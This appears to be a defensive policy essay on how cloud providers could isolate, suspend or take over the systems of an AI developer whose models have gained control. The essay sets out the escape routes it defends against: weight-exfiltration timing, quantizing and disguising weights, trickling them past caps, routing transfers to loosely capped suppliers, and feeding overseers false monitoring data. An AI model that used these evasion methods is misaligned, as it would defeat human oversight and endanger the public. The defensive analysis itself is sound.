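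Even if the contracts include Musk's condition, it might not help much against a compromised developer. The condition covers AI that "engages in actions that harm humanity," but a provider would want to intervene while the AI was still preparing to cause harm. A right to suspend service on reasonable suspicion would be more useful. SpaceX may already have one, since such clauses are common in cloud contracts. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, thought the wording mattered less than who was "running the provision," because Musk can change course abruptly.

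An abrupt withdrawal would be expensive for an honest Anthropic. Before the October expansion, PitchBook (2026), an investment research company, estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, rearranged systems and slower service. Anthropic therefore has good reason to keep plans for moving its work quickly to other suppliers, and AI that controlled the company could use the same plans to survive a cut-off.

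### How fast the weights could leave

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. Together they take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them out over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. Large data centers often have much faster connections. At 100 gigabits per second, copying them would take under three minutes.

The AI could copy the weights over the 10-gigabit link in about 27 minutes, so a provider that needed a day to decide what to do would be far too late. With 90 days' notice, the AI could copy them more than 4,800 times. Even with faster meetings and phone calls, a company couldn't realistically make a major decision in 27 minutes, so the provider would have to slow the copying instead.

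A provider could gain time by capping outgoing traffic. Weights are far larger than most of what leaves a research cluster, such as messages, code and experimental results, so a limit that staff hardly notice can delay a copy of the weights by days. The table shows how long the copy takes at different limits. The last column assumes that the AI first shrinks the model to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, which often reduces its ability only slightly.

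| Limit on outgoing traffic | Full weights, 2 terabytes | Shrunken weights, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 4.6 days |

A provider's response time also determines how low the limit must be. A provider that needs a full day to respond must keep the limit below 185 megabits per second to protect the full weights, or about 46 to protect the shrunken ones. One that needs a week needs limits one-seventh as high.

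However, the day starts when the copying starts, which may be before anyone notices. An AI could also send the weights out in small pieces over several months, staying under any limit that allowed normal work. To catch this, a provider would need to track the total data leaving each cluster as well as the speed, and ask for an explanation when the total grew too large.

Caps are much harder to apply to clusters that serve customers. A site answering a million people at once, sending each person 50 four-byte words or word fragments a second, needs 1.6 gigabits per second for the text alone, so the cap cannot be lower than that. An AI that disguised the weights as a tenth of this traffic could copy them out in a little over a day. Images and long files would require a higher cap. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping unreleased models off the machines that serve customers.

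Anthropic announced early versions of such limits around the systems that hold its weights when it strengthened its security in May 2025. Limits that a developer runs itself defend well against thieves, but an AI that controlled the developer's network settings could lift them. The provider would have to enforce a second limit at its own network switches, and change it only after speaking to people at the developer whom the AI could not impersonate.

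A cap on transfers would also need exceptions, because a developer with eight suppliers has to send new weights to all of them. An AI could use an approved transfer to move a model to the supplier with the loosest limits, then copy it out from there. The provider could allow large transfers only to listed addresses at other suppliers, but this protection would depend on those suppliers having caps too.

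A cap would not stop an AI from sending out small files, such as passwords, research notes or the code for training a model, all of which may fit in a few megabytes. These would help it less than the weights, since it would need a large amount of computing power to train a new model from them.

Colgan and colleagues accept that shutting off a data center is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown. Once a rogue AI has spread around the world, the remaining options are grim. Michael Vermeer, writing for the research institute RAND, examined three: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI built to counter the rogue one. Disconnecting a few research clusters by mistake would do trivial harm compared with either of the first two.

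### Several suppliers at once

A provider that acts alone removes only its own share of a developer's computing. Anthropic's minimum payments to the hyperscalers and its expected SpaceX bill give a rough idea of these shares. Based on Sean's yearly averages for the hyperscalers and Zinner's monthly figure for SpaceX, SpaceX would supply about 52 percent of the four companies' total, Google 23 percent, Amazon 15 percent and Microsoft 9 percent. The estimate uses minimums for the hyperscalers and leaves out smaller suppliers, but it shows that Amazon could switch off everything it rents to Anthropic and leave most of the company's computing running.

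If one provider cut Anthropic off, the remaining providers might unknowingly help the AI recover. Anthropic's software already assigns work across several clouds, so it could treat the lost cluster as an ordinary outage and restart important jobs elsewhere. The first cut-off would also warn the AI that other providers might follow, and it could move weights or hide its work before they did.

The suppliers would therefore need to act within minutes of one another. Suppose there are eight, and each has an 80 percent chance of acting within an hour of a warning. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all eight act in time is 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 17 percent. Raising each supplier's chance to 95 percent raises the combined chance to 66 percent. Real decisions would not be independent, since the suppliers could all believe the same warning or all doubt it. Still, the more suppliers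 a developer has, the more it matters that they agree on a response in advance.

Cutting off most of a developer's computing power would still help against an AI that needed a huge cluster to train its successor, but it would help much less against a few thousand copies of an AI waiting for a chance to escape.

Anthropic's mix of suppliers is also changing. It told investors that Anthropic Direct, its program of leased chips in dedicated data centers, would replace some of the expensive short-term computing it now buys. Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops. Outside companies will manage the new sites and could still close the buildings. But they may not have a hyperscaler's control plane, security staff or experience of suspending customers at night, which could make a quick and precise cut-off harder than it would be with a cloud provider.

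### Emergency plans

The proposals that reached the US Congress in 2026 deal mainly with the power to order a shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to do so. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the triggers would include a loss-of-control event, or unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A developer that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

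This approach is poorly suited to a compromised developer, because the order would go to the company whose systems the AI controlled. Its executives might try to comply and find that they could not, or they might receive false confirmation that the model was off. The fine would not deter the AI. An order to the developer's cloud providers would avoid these problems, as long as officials knew who the providers were and could reach them.

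Other bills followed in September. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) lists the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act, which Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr. introduced. In November, California's governor released recommendations that included authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with similar federal powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that none of the November proposals had become law and that their summaries did not specify what evidence would count as an emergency.

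Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. They also warn that a capable AI would try to influence the people who could order a shutdown, perhaps by persuading or threatening them, or by showing them false monitoring data so that they saw no reason to act. Their definition of loss of control, taken from a 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness, covers situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI.

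Cloud providers and developers could agree in writing, without waiting for a law, that a provider's on-duty engineer may isolate a research cluster for up to 24 hours after a warning from any two people on a short list. The list should include staff from both companies, with phone numbers that do not depend on the developer's systems. The cluster would stay isolated while senior executives decided whether to restore it, so the AI could not send out weights in the meantime. The rule would need safeguards, since a rival or the AI itself might impersonate someone on the list to disrupt honest work.

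The companies would also have to practice. Bureau of AI recommends that organizations record how they would disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else would stop working, then rehearse the procedure in a discussion and later in a live drill. For a developer with several suppliers, a live drill could begin with an unannounced call to all of them at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Each supplier would isolate one small research cluster, and the organizers would time every stage from the call to the last blocked connection. The organizers should also try to send a harmless 2-terabyte file out of each cluster when the drill begins, and count how many suppliers stop the file before it arrives.

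## What it would mean for a provider to take over a developer's systems

Isolating a compromised developer's clusters stops the AI from reaching anyone outside, and switching them off stops it altogether. But either step cuts off the developer's customers and may leave investigators unable to read the machines. In a step-in, the provider would take control of the developer's machines, data or models and decide what ran on them. It could then keep services running for businesses that rely on them, save logs and weights before the AI deleted them, and let outside experts examine the models.

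These jobs differ greatly in size. Serving a frontier model to the public takes tens of thousands of chips and constant contact with customers' data. Saving evidence mostly takes disk space, and examining a model takes little computing. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary servers with 16 of these chips between them could hold a 2-terabyte model with about 250 gigabytes to spare. A provider could therefore take over enough of the developer's systems to study the AI without also running the business that sells it.

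### What a provider would need

Each cloud provider already controls the machines it runs for a developer, but a single provider no longer runs all of them. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft alone, but it has since agreed to run services on Google's cloud and planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Anthropic also leases some of its chips from Broadcom, for a quarterly fee according to Rijo. A company that took over a hall full of those chips would probably need Broadcom's consent.

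An AI that controlled the developer's key server could delete the encryption keys, leaving the provider with disks it could not decrypt. A provider can count on having usable weights only for the models it hosts and sells itself. These might not include the AI that took over the developer, which could be a newer model that the developer used only internally.

The provider would need the developer's source code to run the models and interpret the logs. It would also need people who know which of the thousands of computing jobs matter, and where AI has written most of the code, even the developer's engineers may know parts of it poorly. Finally, the provider would need legal authority, because otherwise the developer could sue to get its systems back, and the AI might be instructing the lawyers.

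The table shows what Microsoft and Amazon already appear to have, based on the companies' public statements and AWS's description of Bedrock. Their private contracts may give them more.

| Requirement | Microsoft, for OpenAI | Amazon, for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | those on Azure | those on AWS |
| Encryption keys | probably, for models it hosts | probably, for models on Bedrock |
| Weights | working copies of the models it sells, and a license to more | working copies of the models it sells |
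| Source code | rights to the code for running and fine-tuning models | copies of Anthropic's inference and training software |
| Staff | its own AI researchers | the engineers who run Bedrock |
| Legal authority | a license to the technology | no public right beyond reselling |

### The crisis of November 2023

Microsoft came close to absorbing much of OpenAI in November 2023, when a nonprofit's board still controlled the company. On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had built products on its models, but it had no seat on the board. According to GeekWire, which drew on more than 200 court documents, Microsoft's leaders learned of the dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

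By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them when the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday night, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would join Microsoft with colleagues to lead a new research team. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they stood to lose. Nadella later gave a figure of up to $29 billion in testimony, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, expected hundreds of technical staff to move. The plan ended on Tuesday, when Altman returned to OpenAI with a new board.

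Nadella insisted throughout that Microsoft could carry on. In a statement Microsoft (2023) posted on the day of the dismissal, he said the company had "full access to everything we need" for its plans. He went further in remarks quoted by Windows Central, saying customers need not worry even if OpenAI disappeared the next day, because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

The price Microsoft was ready to pay suggests that it still needed OpenAI's people, even though it already had the machines and a license to the technology. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had feared a mass departure of OpenAI's employees and had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or founding a rival. During the events he described, Semafor argued that hiring the two men, and the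 researchers likely to follow them, would complete what Microsoft already had through its rights and technical knowledge. Microsoft never had to manage without them, so it is unknown how well it would have done.

Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff also weakened the board that was supposed to oversee the company, whatever Nadella intended. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the offer made the staff's threats to leave more credible. According to California Insider, she said this gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return.

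The same could happen at a compromised developer. If its board ordered a suspect model shut down, executives who trusted the model might threaten to take their work to a provider that already had the right to run it. A step-in plan therefore has to specify who can activate it, and discontented staff should not be able to do so alone.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft wanted rights to OpenAI's work because it had given up much of its own. GeekWire reported that Nadella told the court Microsoft could not afford supercomputers for both its own researchers and OpenAI, so it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI."

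Microsoft's current rights to OpenAI's technology come mainly from an agreement of October 28, 2025, which the companies announced in matching posts (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most human work. Microsoft also keeps its rights to model weights and architecture, and to the code for running and fine-tuning models. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last through 2030 or until an independent panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

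Microsoft has the shorter research rights to models that OpenAI intends only for internal deployment or research. This matters for a step-in because a compromise would probably begin with models that OpenAI was using internally. Those rights would lapse once the panel verified AGI, about when outsiders would most need to inspect the models. The panel can verify AGI only after OpenAI declares it, so AI that controlled the company might try to end Microsoft's rights early by declaring AGI, although it would still have to convince the panel.

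The companies revised the agreement in April 2026. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI published the same terms. Neither company mentioned the research rights, so the October rules probably still apply to them.

Microsoft's license lets it use OpenAI's technology but not run the company. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Nadella said Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's chip program, and that consumer hardware was the only technology it had no rights to. Microsoft could set up its own copy of a licensed model on Azure, but nothing in the published terms would let its engineers log in to OpenAI's clusters at Oracle, read OpenAI's internal messages or remove its executives. Nadella testified at the trial that Microsoft had rights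 to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control over the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026).

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI adds little to its power to take over OpenAI's systems. In December 2023, while a British regulator was examining the partnership, Microsoft argued that it owned no part of OpenAI (Bass and Nylen, 2023, *Microsoft says it's not an OpenAI shareholder*). It now owns about 27 percent. GeekWire found that Microsoft's 2019 investment came with an effective veto over mergers, restructuring and other major decisions, but a Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights." Microsoft could hold up OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but a veto does not let it give orders to OpenAI's staff.

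### How other industries take over a failing company

Other industries have ways to take over a failing company's work without interrupting it. When a private company builds and runs a hospital or toll road for a public authority, its lenders often sign a separate agreement with the authority. If the company defaults, the authority must warn the lenders before ending the contract. The lenders may then appoint someone to run the project and fix the breach, or find a new contractor. Standard British contracts of this kind have also let the authority step in when there is a serious risk to health, safety or the environment.

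Utilities and banks have special insolvency procedures because their customers cannot wait for an ordinary bankruptcy. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, a court appointed special administrators whose main duty was to keep about 1.5 million customers supplied. They ran the company for about a year, until its rival Octopus Energy took over the customers.

American bank regulators work faster. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023. By Monday the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had moved the deposits into a temporary bridge bank with a new chief executive. The FDIC offered the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay, for much the same reason that Microsoft planned to hire OpenAI's staff.

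Software customers use a simpler arrangement called escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. An AI developer could deposit weights and encryption keys the same way, so that AI inside the company could not destroy the only copies. The neutral company would have to test each deposit, since a compromised developer might hand over the wrong weights.

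These examples suggest that a developer and its providers should agree in advance on what would trigger a step-in, who would be in charge and when it would end. The person in charge need not work for the provider, which may compete with the developer. A court could appoint an administrator to make the decisions while the provider supplied machines and engineers.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because new managers at a compromised developer could not trust the company's main product even if they replaced every executive. Bulb's administrators could keep using its meters, accounts and software because none of these was working against them.

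### The danger of inheriting the suspect models

Suppose that Microsoft took over OpenAI's newest models to spare customers an outage. Its engineers would copy the weights into Azure accounts, install the software that came with them, and connect both to Microsoft's login, storage and billing systems. Someone at Microsoft would also have to restore permissions to the agents that had been working for customers. The people who meant to contain the AI would then have helped get it running inside a much larger company, whose software handles email and documents for businesses and governments around the world.

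Ordinary business plans could spread the models further. On the podcast, Nadella said Microsoft would use OpenAI's models "to the maximum across all of our products" for the next seven years and train some of them further on its own data. The resulting models might keep any hidden aims the originals had. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave models hidden harmful behaviors and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them.

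A takeover by the provider might even benefit a patient AI. The provider's engineers would face unfamiliar code, anxious customers and a shortage of people who understood the system. The AI could explain the code it had written, fix faults quickly and make itself hard to do without. The engineers might come to rely on it within a week, despite having good reason to distrust it when they arrived.

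### Taking over without running the suspect models

The danger is greatest if the provider needs the suspect models to keep services running, but often it would not. It could serve older models from before the compromise, some of which it may already host in its own accounts. Customers would have less capable models, but a withdrawal need not be a disaster. Lawfare recounts that a US government restriction took Fable 5 offline and was later lifted. That case was easy because customers had only just received the model. Losing a model that their products had relied on for a year would hurt them much more.

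The provider would also have to decide how old a model to go back to. If investigators believed that AI had gained control in March, a model from February might be safe, unless an earlier misaligned model had helped to train it. A model from two years before would be safer but a much weaker product. The provider could instead move customers to a different developer's models. Nadella said Microsoft was building its data centers to support many models, partly so that it would not depend on one. Microsoft's own models were not yet a full substitute. The podcast's host noted that the latest ranked 36th in a public comparison of chatbots.

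Experts could study the suspect models in isolation, on a few servers with no network connection, customer data or outside tools. They should write new software to run the weights, because AI might have tampered with the developer's software. Isolation would not stop a model from misleading the people who questioned it, and an isolated model could not serve the public. A provider could take away a model's tools and permissions before letting customers use it, but the model could still give bad advice or write faulty code.

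If even that seemed too risky, the provider could store the weights and run nothing. A hundred saved versions at 2 terabytes each would take up 200 terabytes, a trivial amount for a cloud company. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of models it releases or uses heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. After stepping in, the provider could encrypt its copies and divide the key among five organizations so that any three could unlock them together. No company could then restart a model alone, and the weights could still be recovered if two organizations lost their parts of the key. A stored model would still tempt thieves, and perhaps future executives who saw a valuable product sitting idle. Deleting it would remove that temptation but also destroy the best evidence of what had gone wrong.

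A provider could use all these methods at once, with an older model for customers, a few sealed servers for the experts and an encrypted archive for everything else. This would work badly if AI had controlled the developer for so long that no model from before then was good enough to sell. The provider would then have to choose between a long outage and running the suspect model. It should make that choice in advance, because during an outage customers would press it to restore the service.

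## Whether a provider would choose to act

A provider that can halt a developer's machines may still decide to wait. The developer is one of its largest customers, and the provider often owns shares in it. Signs that AI had gained control at the developer would probably be ambiguous, but halting the machines would cost the provider revenue and anger customers the same day.

### What providers earn from developers

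Microsoft made about $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of its total. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this is more than Microsoft made from search and advertising. Revenue from OpenAI is growing fast, up from an average of about $6 billion a quarter in the year to June, based on the annual total in Prior (2026), *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year, so a suspension that damaged OpenAI could leave Microsoft with unpaid bills.

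Much of Microsoft's expected growth depends on OpenAI. Earlier in 2026, Windows Central reported that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of signed contracts, or roughly $280 billion. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an estimate based on Microsoft's filings.

Amazon depends much less on what Anthropic pays it. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $11 billion a year, about 6 percent of the $184 billion annual rate of AWS sales that Amazon (2026) reported for the third quarter. Amazon's shares in Anthropic matter more, having brought it pre-tax gains of $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and most of a further $53.4 billion that Amazon reported for the second. Together these sums are more than twice AWS's operating profit for the same six months. Amazon values its stake at $238.7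 billion, and if a suspension reduced that value by 10 percent, the paper loss would exceed two years of Anthropic's minimum payments.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has made even larger gains on its shareholdings, but it does not disclose how much came from Anthropic. Molla, in *Google's business did great*, puts the first-quarter gains at $36.9 billion. Fortune (2026) attributed most of a $99 billion second-quarter gain to Anthropic and SpaceX together, but a Fortune article a day later attributed it mostly to SpaceX. Google owned about 6 percent of SpaceX at the end of 2025, so it also stands to gain from what SpaceX earns by hosting Anthropic.

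The table converts developers' payments into weekly averages. The Anthropic figures use the contract minimums that Sean reported and Zinner's estimate of the full SpaceX bill.

| Provider | Developer | Basis | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | revenue, July to September 2026 | $0.77 billion |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | expected bill at full capacity | $0.72 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | contract minimum | $0.32 billion |
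| Amazon | Anthropic | contract minimum | $0.21 billion |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | contract minimum | $0.13 billion |

### The price of a week's suspension

Suppose that Microsoft's security staff see signs that AI controls part of OpenAI, and consider suspending everything OpenAI runs on Azure for a week. Microsoft would lose about $0.77 billion in revenue. Suppose also that a disaster starting on those machines would cost Microsoft's shareholders $500 billion. If *p* is the chance that the suspension prevents such a disaster, suspending pays on average when

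*p* × $500 billion > $0.77 billion

This is true when *p* is above about 0.15 percent, or 1 in 650.

Even fairly weak evidence could pass this test. If there is a 5 percent chance that the signs are real, a 20 percent chance that the AI would then cause a disaster, and a 50 percent chance that the suspension would stop it, *p* is 0.5 percent, more than three times the threshold. But if OpenAI's other suppliers kept their machines running, the suspension might have only a 10 percent chance of working. That would reduce *p* to 0.1 percent, which is below the threshold, so Microsoft would do better to wait unless the other suppliers joined the suspension.

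The $500 billion is an invented figure, and the threshold changes in proportion to it. The $0.77 billion is revenue rather than profit, but it is probably close to the real loss, because a provider that has already paid for a data center saves little by leaving it idle. Microsoft does not disclose its margin on OpenAI's business, but an analyst quoted in Roytburg's article on Colossus 1 estimated that the original deal there would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, of which more than $2.5 billion would be cash profit.

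### Costs and benefits outside the calculation

OpenAI might sue over a suspension that proved mistaken, or take its business elsewhere. Suppose Microsoft expects $75 billion in profit from OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure, and a week's suspension has a 10 percent chance of ending the relationship. The expected cost of the suspension then rises from $0.77 billion to about $8.3 billion, and the threshold rises with it. A smaller suspension would cost less and might do less harm to the relationship.

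| Suspension | Expected cost to Microsoft | Loss from a disaster | Suspending pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of OpenAI's machines | $0.08 billion | $500 billion | 0.015 percent |
| All of them | $0.77 billion | $500 billion | 0.15 percent |
| All, with a 10 percent chance of losing OpenAI | $8.3 billion | $500 billion | 1.7 percent |
| The same, with a smaller disaster | $8.3 billion | $50 billion | 17 percent |

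The thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so the calculation cannot show that a provider would always find it worthwhile to act. But a small suspension is worthwhile on much weaker evidence than a large one, which is a good reason to start with a few research clusters.

A provider can also tolerate fewer false alarms than the calculation implies. On the basic figures, Microsoft could suspend OpenAI 650 times for each disaster it prevented and still break even. At a week each, those suspensions would total more than 12 years, and OpenAI would have left long before then. A provider can make only a few such mistakes before it loses the customer, so it may save its suspensions for cases that look certain.

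Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who own no Microsoft shares. If the total harm came to $10 trillion, the $500 billion in the example would be only 5 percent of it, and shareholders can never lose more than their shares are worth. The threshold that suits Microsoft is therefore too high for everyone else. Courts could narrow the gap by making providers pay for harm they could have prevented, though it is unclear whether they would hold a cloud company responsible for a tenant's AI. A provider would struggle to argue that nobody had warned it, since Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

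An unnecessary suspension would also harm the developer and its customers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, or about $630 million a week. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of it came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Those customers would have their own losses. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and more than half a million members could not see their savings for about a week. UniSuper recovered with the help of backups it kept with another company.

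If Microsoft suspended OpenAI, its rivals Oracle and Amazon could take over some of the work and revenue, while everyone would share the benefit of preventing a disaster. Executives would also have personal reasons not to act. An executive who halted OpenAI by mistake would have to explain the loss to shareholders within weeks, but one who ignored a warning might never be blamed, since most warnings would come to nothing.

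A provider would have much stronger reasons to act if the AI attacked the provider itself. AWS sells about $3.5 billion of services a week, so it would give up the $0.21 billion that comes from Anthropic to protect the rest. But an AI that quietly ran its own experiments inside Anthropic's clusters would not visibly threaten AWS's other customers.

### Earlier cut-offs

Cloud companies have cut off customers before, sometimes within days. None of the best-known cases involved a misaligned AI, but they show why providers acted and what happened afterward.

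| Provider and customer | Trigger | From warning to action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and WikiLeaks, 2010 | publication of secret US diplomatic cables | about a day after a senator's staff called | back online from Europe within a day |
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | violent posts and the attack on the US Capitol | about eight weeks from Amazon's first complaint, four days from the attack | offline for about five weeks |
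| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025 | European Union sanctions | four days | service restored about eight days later |
| Microsoft and an Israeli military intelligence unit, 2025 | news reports of mass surveillance | about seven weeks | some services disabled |

WikiLeaks moved to Amazon's servers after attackers flooded its own site with traffic. Days later, on November 30, 2010, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about the site, and Amazon removed it the next day. Amazon denied that the government's inquiry was the reason. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing material that WikiLeaks had no rights to and that might endanger people.

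Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, had more warning. Amazon had been sending it examples of violent posts since November 2020, but moved to suspend it only after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. On January 9, Amazon gave notice that it would suspend Parler the following night. Parler sued, arguing that Amazon wanted to help Twitter, a rival network and a larger customer. A federal judge found little evidence of this and refused to order Amazon to restore the service.

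Microsoft probably made a mistake, or at least overreacted, when it suspended service to Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The suspension was a response to European sanctions, which did not apply in India. Nayara's staff lost access to their email and Teams accounts. The company sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the accounts within days.

The Israeli case is the closest to a hidden compromise because the provider did not know what its customer was doing. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. An earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the reports, Microsoft hired outside lawyers and examined its own business records, including payments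 and internal messages, without reading the unit's data. It found support for parts of the reporting and disabled some of the services in late September. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article.

These cases show that a provider can act within days once it has a public reason, but they are weak evidence that it would act on ambiguous signs of misaligned AI. Anyone could read WikiLeaks' documents and Parler's posts, and the European Union published its list of sanctioned companies. At a compromised developer, the evidence might be some unexplained chip use and a worried engineer. No journalist would have written about it, and no rule would set a limit on how much unexplained use was acceptable. Also, none of the four customers was nearly as important to its provider's revenue as OpenAI is to Microsoft's.

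The delays are also discouraging. Microsoft took about seven weeks in the case where it had to investigate, and the customer used that time to move its data. An AI could move its data in minutes or hours unless the provider had already limited its outgoing traffic. WikiLeaks and Parler both came back online using other companies' servers, although Parler took much longer because many companies refused to deal with it. A developer with eight suppliers would already have others to move to.

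### Cut-offs for commercial or political reasons

In June 2026 Amazon raised a safety alarm about Anthropic, despite its large gains on Anthropic's shares. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes media reports that Amazon's researchers tested Claude Fable 5 after its release and found they could get it to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon reported this to the White House, and the government imposed the export control that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some reports suggest that Amazon had told Anthropic first.

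People disagreed about the danger and about Amazon's motive. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal in a model built to write secure code. Amazon may simply have been alarmed, but it also sells rival models through Bedrock and develops its own. One cloud analyst told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases." The episode is good evidence that owning shares in a developer does not guarantee a provider's silence, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether a provider is raising an honest alarm or acting out of commercial interest.

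Anthropic's four largest suppliers all make AI models that compete with Claude, so each could gain from suspending Anthropic. Suppose Google did so for a week, and 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue, at the rate of early 2026, then moved permanently to Google's Gemini models. Google would gain about $1.6 billion a year, and after about ten weeks this would make up for the minimum payments it lost during the suspension. It would also risk a lawsuit and a fall in the value of its Anthropic shares. Owning those shares discourages Google from suspending Anthropic equally, whether its reasons are honest or not.

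The same conflict exists at SpaceX. Elon Musk has claimed a right to reclaim computing power if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but he would be judging a competitor whose product far outsells his own Grok. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data center "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now."

AI developers have used this kind of power too. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Windsurf had done nothing dangerous, but Anthropic's competitor OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy it. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

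A contract could discourage a provider from abusing its power to cut off a developer, without requiring the provider to be certain before it acts. It might let the provider isolate a research cluster for a day on reasonable suspicion, then require an independent reviewer to examine the evidence. If the reviewer found no reasonable grounds, the provider would pay the developer's losses. If the grounds were reasonable but the alarm was false, a fund supported by the developer and all the suppliers would pay instead. American banks have a similar protection, since customers cannot sue them for reporting suspicious transactions to the government. Limiting the first step to research clusters would also reduce the provider's commercial temptation to act, because the developer's customers would have no outage that might make them leave.

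### Government orders carried out through providers

A government order could remove much of the risk for a provider. Microsoft could tell OpenAI that it had no choice, and if officials sent the same order to every supplier at once, no rival would take the business. In the earlier example, removing the 10 percent chance of losing OpenAI would lower the threshold from 1.7 percent back to 0.15 percent. Two disputes over Anthropic in 2026 showed that how providers handle such orders depends on how clear the orders are and whom they address.

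In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude. The government normally reserves this label for foreign threats. The legal definition, which Fortune (2026) quotes, covers the danger that an adversary might sabotage a system or secretly build harmful functions into it. Some compromised developers would fit that definition, but the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI.

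Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had already gone further. In a late February post, he asserted that companies doing business with the US military could no longer do any business with Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found the legal basis unclear but warned of disastrous consequences for Anthropic, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested billions in it and also supplied the military. Taken literally, the ban would have made Anthropic's main cloud providers choose between their military contracts and one of their largest customers.

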